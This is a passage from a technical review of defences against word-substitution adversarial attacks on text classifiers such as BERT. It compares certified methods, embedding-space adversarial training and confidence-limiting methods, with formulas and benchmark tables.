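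A convolutional network trained using bounds on the effect of permitted substitutions had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on IMDB, meaning that it provably classified every permitted version of that share of test reviews correctly. Its accuracy under a genetic attack on the same reviews was 75.0%. Exhaustive accuracy, which could not be measured directly because the reviews had too many permitted versions, therefore lies between these two figures. For a network trained on random substitutions, the figures were 0.3% and 35.2%, too far apart to give a useful estimate of its true robustness. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours. Training with the bounds reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

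### Searching the convex hull

A box includes a lot of space that contains no synonyms. Dong and colleagues replace the box with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the synonyms' embeddings. In the example, the hull is the triangle with the three words at its corners. It excludes the impossible corner of the box, and the lowest $z$ inside it is 0.8, the true minimum.

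Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the synonyms. If $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{iT}$ are the permitted words at position $i$, including the original, and $e(s)$ is the embedding of $s$, then

$$\hat e_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{ij}\, e(s_{ij}), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\,b_{ik}}}.$$

The second formula turns any numbers $b_{ij}$ into positive weights that add up to 1, so the developer can adjust the $b_{ij}$ freely with gradients and the point will stay in the hull.

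The most damaging point is often a blend such as 40% "fantastic", 35% "marvelous" and 25% "terrific", which no attacker can type. ASCC, short for adversarial sparse convex combination, discourages blends with an entropy penalty. For a text of $L$ words, it looks for the weights that achieve

$$\max_{b}\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid e)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid \hat e)\big) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} H(a_i), \qquad H(a_i) = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}.$$

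The KL divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities move when the embeddings change from $e$ to $\hat e$. The entropy $H$ is zero when one word has all the weight and 1.10 when three words share it equally. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the damage at the point found. On IMDB, the penalty at its recommended setting of $\alpha = 10$ raised a convolutional network's accuracy under the PWWS search from 61.6% to 75.7%. Under the genetic attack, it added only 3.1 points.

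Training on a blend also updates the embedding of every synonym in it, while training on one altered text updates only the embeddings of the words used. Much of the protection seems to come from these embeddings. When Dong and colleagues froze ASCC's embeddings and trained a recurrent network on them in the ordinary way, the network had 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% using ordinary GloVe vectors.

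Dirichlet neighbourhood ensemble (DNE), introduced in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), also uses the same hull. It chooses starting points with random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, set to favour points near a single word. A few gradient steps then move each point in a harmful direction, and the network trains on all the points along the way. At test time, DNE again draws random points around each word and combines the predictions for 16 such versions of the text.

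Zhou and colleagues compared DNE with other defences on IMDB, using a recurrent network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PWWS | Under the genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| On adversarial examples | 85.6% | 35.4% | 32.0% |
| Random synonyms | 89.7% | 37.7% | 8.1% |
| Interval bounds | 76.8% | 72.2% | 64.3% |
| DNE | 88.2% | 82.3% | 77.2% |

DNE beats interval bounds in every column, but it doesn't prove robustness, because a gradient search of the hull can miss the worst point, just as a search over words can.

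ASCC's results were similarly even across attacks, with 79.0% under the genetic attack and 77.1% under PWWS for the recurrent network. Dong and colleagues conclude that ASCC does not overfit to a particular attack algorithm. This is a fair conclusion about search methods, but both attacks took words from the same list that the defence had used, the eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors. The results therefore don't show how well ASCC defends against substitutions from outside that list.

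### Averaging over random substitutions

SAFER takes a vote over copies of a text in which words are randomly replaced from sets of related words. The vote provides a proof of robustness, and it works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs. Let $g(x, c)$ be the probability that a random version of text $x$ gets the label $c$.

If an attacker changes "fantastic" to "marvelous", SAFER draws its random replacements from the set for "marvelous" instead. When the two sets share 95 of their 100 words, the change makes no difference in 95% of draws. Let $q_i$ be the smallest such overlap between word $i$ and any of its permitted synonyms. The attacker can then shift the probability of any label by at most

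$$q = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{L} q_i,$$

and the answer is safe if the correct label leads the runner-up by more than $2q$.

Suppose the correct label gets 90% of the draws and the other label 10%, a lead of 0.80. If three words in the review have an overlap of 0.95 and the rest have an overlap of 1, then $q$ is 0.14 and the review is certified, because $2q$ is 0.29, which is less than the lead. With ten such words, $2q$ is just over 0.80 and the certificate fails. Long reviews can still pass because most words have an overlap of 1 and don't increase $q$. SAFER builds a word's random set by following chains of synonyms, up to 100 words. If the whole chain has fewer than 100 words, every word in it has the same random set and the overlap is exactly 1.

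*SAFER* reports a certified accuracy of 87.35% for BERT on IMDB, where TextFooler had cut an ordinary BERT's accuracy to 20.1%. The certificates are based on sampling, so each has a small chance of error, for example 1%.

Random substitution without a certificate has a mixed record. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, replaced a random share of the words with synonyms in both training and testing. This raised a recurrent network's accuracy on IMDB under PWWS from 26.3% to 82.2%. Zhou and colleagues tried much the same idea as a baseline and got 37.7%. The difference may be that Wang and Wang's classifier draws one random version of the text for each query, so its probabilities vary between queries and may mislead the attacker's search. Zhou and colleagues averaged over several versions, which gives the attacker a steadier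 signal.

### What a certificate promises

A certificate holds however the attacker searches the declared set of substitutions, whether by greedy search, particle swarm or a method not yet invented, and however many queries the attacker makes. It also holds if the attacker knows the whole defence, including its parameters.

The guarantee covers only words in the set. Suppose "wondrous", which is not in the set, has the embedding (0.1, 0.9) in the earlier example. The neuron then gives $2(0.1) - 0.9 = -0.7$, far below the proven minimum of 0.6. The proof is still correct, but one word outside the set voids the guarantee for the whole text, even if every other change is in the set.

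SAFER's results on IMDB show how large the difference can be in practice. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the attacker used a different synonym source from the defender, and a BERT model protected by SAFER had 39.5% accuracy under TextFooler. This is consistent with SAFER's certified accuracy of 87.35%, because the certificate covered a different synonym list and a version of SAFER that used majority voting, whereas the benchmark averaged logits.

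Certified accuracies are also hard to compare unless they use the same synonym lists. Interval bounds certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews in Jia and colleagues' experiments and 79.74% when *SAFER* repeated the test with its own synonym sets. A developer can raise the figure by declaring fewer synonyms, without improving the classifier.

### Growth bounds

Two recent methods bound the classifier's sensitivity directly. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) introduces the growth bound matrix $M$, whose entry $M_{ij}$ is a ceiling on how fast output $i$ can change as input coordinate $j$ changes. If a substitution moves coordinate $j$ by $\delta_j$, output $i$ can change by at most $\sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j|$. The training objective adds the sum of all the entries of $M$ to the loss, which pushes the ceilings down. In 2026, Bouri and colleagues added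 a second ceiling, $T_{ijk}$, on how fast the slopes themselves can change:

$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \;\le\; \sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j| \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk} |\delta_j| |\delta_k|.$$

Since the first sum is already a valid upper bound, the second can't tighten the guarantee for the same network. It serves as a training penalty that keeps the network smooth.

For a convolutional network, both penalties depend only on the network's weights, so training needs no synonym list. The guarantee does need one, to set the maximum size of $\delta$. Both papers allow each word to be replaced by any of its eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in GloVe space. Both also call it unrealistic for other certified defences to assume access to the attacker's synonyms.

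The papers report "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB (2025) and 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a topic-classification dataset (2026), but both figures are the accuracy that remained after the PSO attack. Jia and colleagues and *SAFER* use "certified accuracy" for the share of texts for which a bound proves the answer safe. The 2025 and 2026 papers don't report that share. Their figures therefore belong with the other results under attack, and a better search could lower them.

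Bouri and colleagues' 90.7% counts only texts that the classifier got right before the attack. The classifier's clean accuracy on Yahoo! Answers was 63.3%, so its accuracy under attack over all texts is about $0.633 \times 0.907$, or 57%. Bouri and colleagues report a gain of 23.4 points over the 2025 method's 67.3%. But the 2025 paper describes its measure simply as accuracy under attack on randomly sampled test texts. If the 67.3% counts all of those texts, the newer method did about 10 points worse.

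The 2025 paper also reports 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB for a classifier built on BERT, only 1.5 points below its clean accuracy. The bound covers only the layers on top of a frozen BERT and does not limit how far BERT's output moves when a word changes, so the theory doesn't explain such a strong result. The recalibration test that exposed overconfident classifiers would be a sensible check on that result.

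### Taking the attacker's list away

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how much knowing the attacker's synonyms helps a defender. They trained two versions of BERT on AG News with each of three defenses, SAFER, DNE and ASCC. One version used the attacker's synonym set, which was built from counter-fitted vectors, and the other used a set built from plain GloVe vectors.

| Defence | Clean, different list | Clean, attacker's list | Under TextFooler, different list | Under TextFooler, attacker's list |
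|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 93.8% | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 93.4% | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 91.4% | 28.2% | 39.0% |

An undefended BERT had 19.1% accuracy under the same attack, so defending with a different synonym list from the attacker's still helped. Under TextBugger, which also misspells words, using the attacker's list instead raised accuracy by 14 points for SAFER and DNE and by 7 points for ASCC.

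Knowing the attacker's synonyms helps a defender considerably, but most of the accuracy loss remains. TextFooler reduced SAFER's accuracy by 62.5 points when SAFER used a different synonym list from the attacker's, and by 47.2 points when it used the same list. By this measure, not knowing the synonyms accounts for about a quarter of the loss for SAFER and DNE, and less than a fifth for ASCC. The rest comes from substitutions the defender knew about. In the benchmark, the attacker can choose from up to 50 replacements per word, whereas ASCC and DNE were developed with eight, and none of the three training methods checks every combination.

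The GloVe list differed from the attacker's list in quality as well as content, so the experiment may overstate the value of knowing the attacker's synonyms. Plain GloVe vectors often put opposites such as "expensive" and "cheaper" close together, so a defender with the GloVe list trained on some false synonyms. This probably did little harm for news topics, since an article about cheaper oil is still business news, and clean accuracy was slightly higher with the GloVe list. It could matter more for film reviews. Training on a third list of good quality, such as WordNet's, would separate the effect of list quality from the effect of knowing the attacker's synonyms.

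Li and colleagues also measured the overlap between the defender's and attacker's synonym lists. Of the words in the defender's list, 69.7% appeared in the attacker's vocabulary. For those words, the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms.

These figures measure how much of the defender's list the attacker shares, but the defender's safety depends on how much of the attacker's list the defender covers. If both have 10 synonyms for a word and 73% of the defender's are shared, the defender has prepared for 73% of the attacker's choices. If the attacker has 50 synonyms, the same overlap covers only about 15% of them. Even at 73% coverage, three replacements picked at random from the attacker's list would all be on the defender's list only 39% of the time, and a real attacker picks replacements that fool the classifier rather than picking at random.

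### Is it fair to assume a list?

Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender knows the attacker's synonyms, because no defender can restrict which words an attacker uses. They recommend that future work evaluate defences without access to the attacker's list. This is sensible advice for anyone choosing a defence, because someone writing spam has no reason to pick substitutes only from a word's eight nearest neighbours in a particular vector space. The results first published for SAFER, DNE and ASCC give little idea of how well these defences would work against such an attacker.

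A defender still has good reason to declare a synonym list. "Robust to synonym substitution" is too vague to prove or disprove, but with a declared list, anyone can check whether the classifier is right on every version of a review that the list allows. Attacks that fail for accidental reasons, such as extreme confidence or voting, also can't inflate a proof's result. Testing with a different synonym source is partly arbitrary too, since the result depends on which source the tester chooses.

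A paper can report both certified accuracy on the listed synonyms and a score against other synonyms. If the certified accuracy is high and the other score is low, the developer can conclude that the list is too short. If the classifier also fails on listed words, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, a longer list won't be enough.

### Would a longer list solve the problem?

Adding words to the defender's synonym list makes more substitution attacks foreseen, and a complete list would make all of them foreseen. However, the available experiments suggest that the drawbacks of expanding the list become substantial well before it is complete.

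*SAFER* varied $K$, the number of related words from which it draws random replacements, while keeping the attacker's synonyms the same. The classifier was a convolutional network on IMDB.

| $K$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Up to 100 words, larger sets barely reduce accuracy on unaltered reviews, and they increase the overlap on which the certificate depends. Beyond that, the random replacements are less and less related to the original word. At 1,000, the two columns are nearly equal, but only because the classifier is wrong on a third of unaltered reviews. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* describes the same trade-off in SAFER, which gains some robustness while its clean accuracy falls from 96% to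 82%. The paper attributes this to the links that SAFER makes between unrelated words.

DNE shows a similar pattern. During training, Zhou and colleagues expand the hull to include synonyms of synonyms, which is necessary because DNE samples around whatever word it receives. If the attacker has replaced "fantastic" with "marvelous", DNE samples from the neighbours of "marvelous". Without the expansion, accuracy under the genetic attack fell by 45 points from 75.4%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Giving the more distant words greater weight helped less. In one series of settings, it raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 75.6% to 78.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.6% to 81.6%.

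In both cases, the larger set made the defence work better against the same attacker. None of these studies lengthened the list of declared synonyms and then attacked with words from another source, which would be the direct test. But the mathematics gives some idea of the drawbacks of a longer list. In SAFER, each extra synonym can only lower the smallest overlap $q_i$, so the random sets have to grow as well, with the effects shown in the table. With interval bounds, adding "wondrous" to the earlier example would lower the proven minimum from 0.6 to −0.7, and training would have to rearrange the embeddings to raise it again. Even with only eight neighbours per word, ASCC cut BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB from 92.2% to 77.5%, although Li and colleagues later measured 87.8% with their own version.

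*SAFER* also suggests handling unlisted words by adding an "unknown word" token to every word's synonym set. If the classifier read every unlisted replacement as that token, the certificate would cover them all. But *SAFER* lets the attacker change every word, so the attacker could turn the whole review into unknown words, leaving nothing to classify. The idea could work only with a strict limit on how many words the attacker can change.

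A synonym list may not be the best basis for a defense. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, FreeLB++, which perturbs embeddings without using any synonyms, had 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News. SAFER, DNE and ASCC all had lower accuracy, even though they used the attacker's synonym list.

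## Which training methods do not need to know the attack?

Embedding-space methods such as FreeLB++ need neither a synonym list nor attacked texts. Other methods limit the classifier's confidence or change how its inner layers represent a text, and they don't need a synonym list either. With these methods, the developer doesn't have to guess which words the attacker will substitute, but still has to decide how large a disturbance the classifier should withstand.

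### Perturbing the embeddings

Most embedding-space training uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which image researchers use to generate adversarial pictures. Let $X$ be the embeddings of a text, with one row per word, and let $\delta$ be a table of changes to them. The developer trains the classifier on the most harmful change within a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell_\theta(X + \delta,\, y) \Big].$$

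The norm $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the changes, so the words of a text share one allowance. PGD starts from a small random $\delta_0$ and repeats the update

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left( \delta_t + \alpha\, \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|} \right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_\delta\, \ell_\theta(X + \delta_t,\, y).$$

The gradient $g_t$ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Dividing it by its length makes every step $\alpha$ long. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ shortens $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ whenever it is longer than that.

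Suppose there are only two numbers to change, the gradient is (3, 4) and $\alpha$ is 0.03. The gradient has length 5, so the first step from zero goes to (0.018, 0.024). A second step in the same direction would bring the total length to 0.06. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the projection pulls the point back to (0.03, 0.04).

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and updating the parameters takes one more of each. Training with five steps therefore takes about six times as much computation as ordinary training.

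### FreeLB

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, found a way to use more of this computation. PGD trains the network only on the final perturbed point and discards the others. But the backward pass that gives the gradient for $\delta$ can also give the gradient for the network's parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB keeps the parameter gradients from all $K$ steps and updates the network once with their average:

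$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta(X + \delta_t,\, y),$$

where $\tau$ is the learning rate. This is like training on a batch $K$ times as large, which explains the name, short for "free large-batch". The network also learns from points at several distances from the original text, not just the farthest one.

Zhu and colleagues developed FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary texts, not to stop attackers. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. In image classification, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, sometimes by 10 points or more.

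An adversary that perturbs embeddings is stronger than one that edits text only if its limit, $\epsilon$, is large enough to include the points that match real substitutions. Zhu and colleagues call theirs "strictly stronger" because it can also reach points that match no word. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *SemRoDe* that real substitutions often move the embeddings further than $\epsilon$ allows. In that case, training misses many of the substitutions available to an attacker, even though it covers many points that no attacker can use.

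### FreeLB++

Li and colleagues noted that developers usually set $\epsilon$ very low, for example at 0.01. FreeLB++ removes the projection and takes more steps. The perturbation still can't grow without limit, because every step has length $\alpha$:

$$\|\delta_t\| \;\le\; \|\delta_{t-1}\| + \alpha \;\le\; \dots \;\le\; \|\delta_0\| + t\alpha.$$

If the starting point has length 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 0.03, the length can reach at most 0.20 after five steps and 0.95 after thirty. FreeLB++ therefore replaces the explicit limit with one that depends on the number of steps.

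To find out how much the limit matters, Li and colleagues varied it for BERT on AG News. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Limit $\epsilon$ | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| None | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

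Raising the limit more than doubled PGD's accuracy under TextFooler without reducing clean accuracy. The last two rows are identical, as expected if the steps add up to less than 1. FreeLB also improved greatly under TextFooler, but not under BERT-Attack.

Clean accuracy peaked at five steps, and accuracy under attack fell once FreeLB++ took more than thirty. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because the perturbed points stop resembling the original text. Formento and colleagues illustrate this by finding the nearest word to each perturbed embedding. After about thirty steps, "Tiger Woods already lost out on the majors" became "Tiger Woods strong lost partners love the majors". However, they report a step size of 5 for this example, which allows perturbations far longer than 0.95.

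### The benchmark ranking

The benchmark by Li and colleagues compares eleven defences, all using BERT. MixADA augments the training data and also trains on blends of examples. TA-VAT is another embedding-space method, and InfoBERT adds penalties based on information theory. SAFER, DNE and ASCC use synonym lists that differ from the attacker's. All figures are accuracy under attack.

| Defence | Developer must supply | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
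|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | An attack | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | An attack | 37.5% | 39.1% | 19.0% | 7.6% |
| SAFER | Synonyms | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| DNE | Synonyms | 28.7% | 42.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | Synonyms | 28.2% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| RanMASK | Neither | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
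| PGD | Neither | 24.8% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | Neither | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| TA-VAT | Neither | 31.0% | 45.0% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | Neither | 31.8% | 42.4% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| FreeLB++ | Neither | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ comes first in three of the four columns and slightly raised clean accuracy on both datasets (from 94.5% to 95.1% on AG News and from 92.1% to 93.2% on IMDB). Under TextFooler on AG News, it leads data augmentation by 12.9 points, even though augmentation requires the developer to know the attack.

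Under BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB++ ranked only seventh. It was 2.1 points behind the original FreeLB, so the larger perturbations that helped so much against TextFooler did not help here. It was also 1.1 points behind augmentation, a gap that could easily be chance with 1,000 test texts. RanMASK did best, but its clean accuracy was 2.8 points below that of ordinary training.

On IMDB, by contrast, FreeLB++ did much better than FreeLB under both attacks. SAFER came close to FreeLB++ under BERT-Attack, despite using the wrong synonym list. Data augmentation helped little on these long reviews.

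FreeLB++ may rank somewhat too high, since the test attacks seem to have influenced the choice of its number of steps. But PGD with a looser limit on perturbation size also reached 45% accuracy under both attacks on AG News, so the benefit of larger perturbations doesn't depend on that choice.

### A faster method

Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, argue that embedding-space training had looked weak mainly because developers stopped training too early. Clean accuracy settles after a few epochs, but robustness keeps improving. PGD makes long training slow. With ten steps, one epoch on IMDB took about two hours on their graphics card.

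Fast adversarial training (FAT) relies on two observations about IMDB reviews, both based on whether perturbations moved each number up or down. Perturbations made in one large step and in several small ones moved more than 90% of the numbers in the same direction, whereas two unrelated perturbations would agree on about half. Perturbations of the same text in successive epochs agreed on 77% to 97%.

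FAT therefore takes a single step and starts it in the direction that proved harmful in the previous epoch. If $\delta'$ is the previous perturbation of a text with $n$ words and $d$ numbers per embedding, then

$$\delta_0 = \frac{U(0, \epsilon_0) \odot \mathrm{sign}(\delta')}{\sqrt{nd}}, \qquad \delta = \delta_0 + \epsilon\, \frac{g_0}{\|g_0\|}.$$

$U(0, \epsilon_0)$ is a table of random numbers between 0 and $\epsilon_0$, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each old change. Yang and colleagues set $\epsilon_0$ to 0.05 and $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so the perturbation has a length of at most 0.25. FAT takes two backward passes per text in each epoch, while five-step PGD takes six. Thirty epochs of FAT therefore take about as much computation as ten epochs of PGD.

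The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler. Flooding-X limits the classifier's confidence. In QNLI the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in DBpedia it sorts texts into 14 topics.

| Training | AG News | IMDB | DBpedia | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% | 5.3% |
| PGD, 10 epochs | 37.2% | 26.3% | 66.5% | 28.1% |
| Flooding-X | 42.4% | 40.5% | 28.6% | 27.9% |
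| FAT, 10 epochs | 37.1% | 37.8% | – | 29.1% |
| FAT, 30 epochs | 62.3% | 70.8% | 92.0% | 48.3% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. FAT also did well under BERT-Attack, which uses a different source of synonyms. It scored 55.1% on IMDB and 48.0% on AG News, compared with 20.3% and 6.5% for ordinary training.

Most of FAT's advantage over PGD comes from the additional epochs, which FAT completes faster. After ten epochs, FAT is no better than PGD on AG News and only a point better on QNLI. When Yang and colleagues trained PGD for thirty epochs on IMDB, it nearly matched FAT but took about three times as long. Reusing the old perturbations added only 1 to 4 points under TextFooler.

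The size of FAT's lead is less certain. For IMDB and AG News, the BERT figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper. Yang and colleagues ran the other methods themselves with RoBERTa, and FAT's lead over the best of them on IMDB was 7.6 points (74.4% against 66.8% for TA-VAT), down from 30.3 points with BERT.

They don't report how an ordinarily trained classifier performs after thirty epochs, or how FAT performs after recalibration. Both results would be useful because long training can make a classifier extremely confident, which interferes with TextFooler's search. FAT did much better than ordinary training against GBDA, a white-box attack that uses gradients to search over many altered texts at once. Accuracy on IMDB was 46.8% with FAT and 0.4% with ordinary training. But extreme confidence also shrinks the gradients that GBDA needs, so this test doesn't rule it out as an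 explanation for FAT's results.

### Limiting confidence

Some methods use no perturbations. They change the training objective to discourage overconfident predictions, in the hope that this will also make the predictions harder for an attack to flip.

*Label smoothing* lowers the target probability for the correct label. With two labels and a smoothing coefficient of 0.1, the targets are 95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%. The loss is then lowest when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 95%, so the correct label's logit exceeds the other by $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.94, and any larger gap raises the loss.

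*Flooding* keeps the training loss from falling to zero. It replaces the loss $\ell$ with $|\ell - b| + b$, where $b$ is the chosen "flood level". When the loss falls below $b$, training pushes it back up. A level of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct label. Flooding-X uses this idea to defend against attacks on text.

*High-temperature training* divides the logits by a large number, the temperature, during training. At a temperature of 10, a probability of 95% requires a logit lead of 29.4, ten times the lead required at the normal temperature.

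Label smoothing thus discourages large leads, while high-temperature training encourages them. Raina and colleagues reason that an attacker needs more or better substitutions to overcome a larger lead. This explanation is only partial, because if training multiplied all the logits by ten, every substitution would also shift the lead by ten times as much, and the same texts would fool the classifier. Robustness improves only if the lead grows by a larger factor than the effect of a substitution, and Raina and colleagues leave explaining why this happens to future work.

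Wang and Lin compared these methods with embedding-space training. Besides SST2 and MR, they used MRPC, where the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and SciTail, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack by TextFooler.

| Training | SST2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 44.5% |
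| PGD | 8.7% | 12.9% | 9.9% | 50.2% |
| FreeLB | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 47.0% |
| TA-VAT | 10.7% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 52.2% |
| Flooding-X | 11.6% | 5.4% | 7.5% | 49.6% |
| Label smoothing | 12.3% | 13.6% | 6.3% | 48.0% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.5% | 11.1% | 6.0% | 50.8% |
| High temperature | 41.6% | 35.3% | 41.6% | 52.0% |
| High temperature, adjusted | 43.3% | 38.1% | 42.5% | 54.5% |

Embedding-space training did little for BERT and often nothing for other models. On MR, RoBERTa had 6.8% accuracy with ordinary training and 5.5% to 6.3% with the three embedding-space methods. On SST2, BGE-M3, a newer model with 567 million parameters, had 6.6% accuracy with ordinary training and 6.4% to 6.7% with the same three methods. PGD also made RoBERTa's training on SST2 take 6.3 times as long, compared with 1.1 or 1.2 times for the methods that limit confidence.

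Short training is a more likely cause of the embedding-space methods' weak results in Wang and Lin's tests than overfitting. Wang and Lin say that these methods often overfit to specific attack patterns, but the methods never train on an attack's texts. Wang and Lin trained for four epochs, and the results for FAT suggest that robustness takes much longer to develop. Their perturbations were also small. Five steps of 0.03 from a starting length of 0.05 can reach only 0.20, so their limit of 1 had no effect. They did not test FreeLB++.

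Label smoothing improved BERT's accuracy on all four datasets by 4 to 10 points. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022) also found that label smoothing makes classifiers more robust, even when the test and training texts come from different domains. That study covered only word-level attacks.

Flooding-X is harder to judge because it ranked second on IMDB and AG News in the comparison by Yang and colleagues but near the bottom for most models here. Wang and Lin argue that keeping the loss high stops the classifier from learning fine distinctions.

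The high-temperature results look best by far, but inflated confidence may account for much of them, so the recalibrated results of Raina and colleagues are a better guide. High-temperature training raised DeBERTa's accuracy on MR by 8 points under TextFooler, 10 under PWWS and 3 under BAE. It also added 7 points under TextFooler to a classifier trained with PGD and 12 to one trained with ASCC. Clean accuracy fell by only about a point.

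The last row of the table is Wang and Lin's own variant, which raises the temperature when the classifier is unsure about a text. Its formula is $T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With two labels, the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature only ranges from 10 to 10.35. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to explain the variant's lead of 1 to 3 points.

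### Aligning clean and attacked texts

Several groups have changed how the classifier represents texts internally. Formento and colleagues found that BERT's final vectors for attacked texts cluster separately from those for clean texts. A classifier that has learned to separate clean positive reviews from clean negative ones may therefore put the boundary in the wrong place for attacked reviews.

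Their method, SemRoDe, adds a penalty for the distance between the two groups of vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\, D(H, H').$$

$H$ contains the vectors of clean texts, $H'$ those of attacked texts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance $D$ that worked best was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its squared form it is

$$D^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(h_1, h_2) + \mathbb{E}\,k(h'_1, h'_2) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(h, h'),$$

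where $k$ measures the similarity of two vectors and is close to 1 when they are close together. If clean and attacked vectors are as similar to each other as they are among themselves, the distance is zero. FLAT, the method that assigns an importance to each word, compares every replaced word with its substitute, while SemRoDe compares whole groups of texts.

SemRoDe doesn't need a synonym list from the developer, but it needs texts altered by some attack. Formento and colleagues trained BERT on MR with one attack at a time and tested each classifier against the other attacks. All the attacks used the same kind of greedy search, the same sentence-similarity threshold and up to 50 candidates per word, so they differed mainly in the source of their synonyms.

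| Training | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% |
| Augmentation with TextFooler | 21.0% | 31.6% | 11.8% |
| A2T | 18.0% | 32.6% | 13.8% |
| FreeLB++ | 26.6% | 32.4% | 16.4% |
| SemRoDe with PWWS | 37.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% |
| SemRoDe with BERT-Attack | 38.2% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| SemRoDe with TextFooler | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% |

SemRoDe worked almost equally well whichever attack it used in training. A classifier trained with PWWS had 38.2% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 39.0% for one trained with TextFooler. In the A2T experiments, by contrast, training with a different synonym source usually gave no more than a third of the benefit. SemRoDe had about the same clean accuracy as ordinary training.

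This is the best result against held-out synonym sources among the methods here, but the similar scores across attacks could also be a sign of inflated confidence. The penalty may have made the classifier's probabilities less informative, which would hinder all these attacks equally. An attack that recalibrates the probabilities would show whether this happened.

When Euclidean distance replaced the MMD, accuracy under TextFooler fell to 8.0%, lower than with ordinary training. The penalty ignores labels, so it could in principle move attacked positive reviews towards clean negative ones. Formento and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with not generating new altered texts for each batch as the classifier changes.

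Under TextFooler, FreeLB++ gained 32.4 points over ordinary training on AG News in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, but only 2.6 points on MR in tests by Formento and colleagues. The benchmark let the attacker change at most 30% of the words in a news item, whereas Formento and colleagues describe no cap, and MR consists of single sentences. Embedding-space training such as FreeLB++ may therefore work better when an attacker can change only a small part of a text. Consistent with this, Raina and colleagues found that PGD and FreeLB each raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on MR by only about 2 points.

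### Changing the inner layers

Latent adversarial training applies PGD to a layer inside the network instead of to the embeddings. Let $f$ be the layers up to a chosen point and $g$ the layers after it. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

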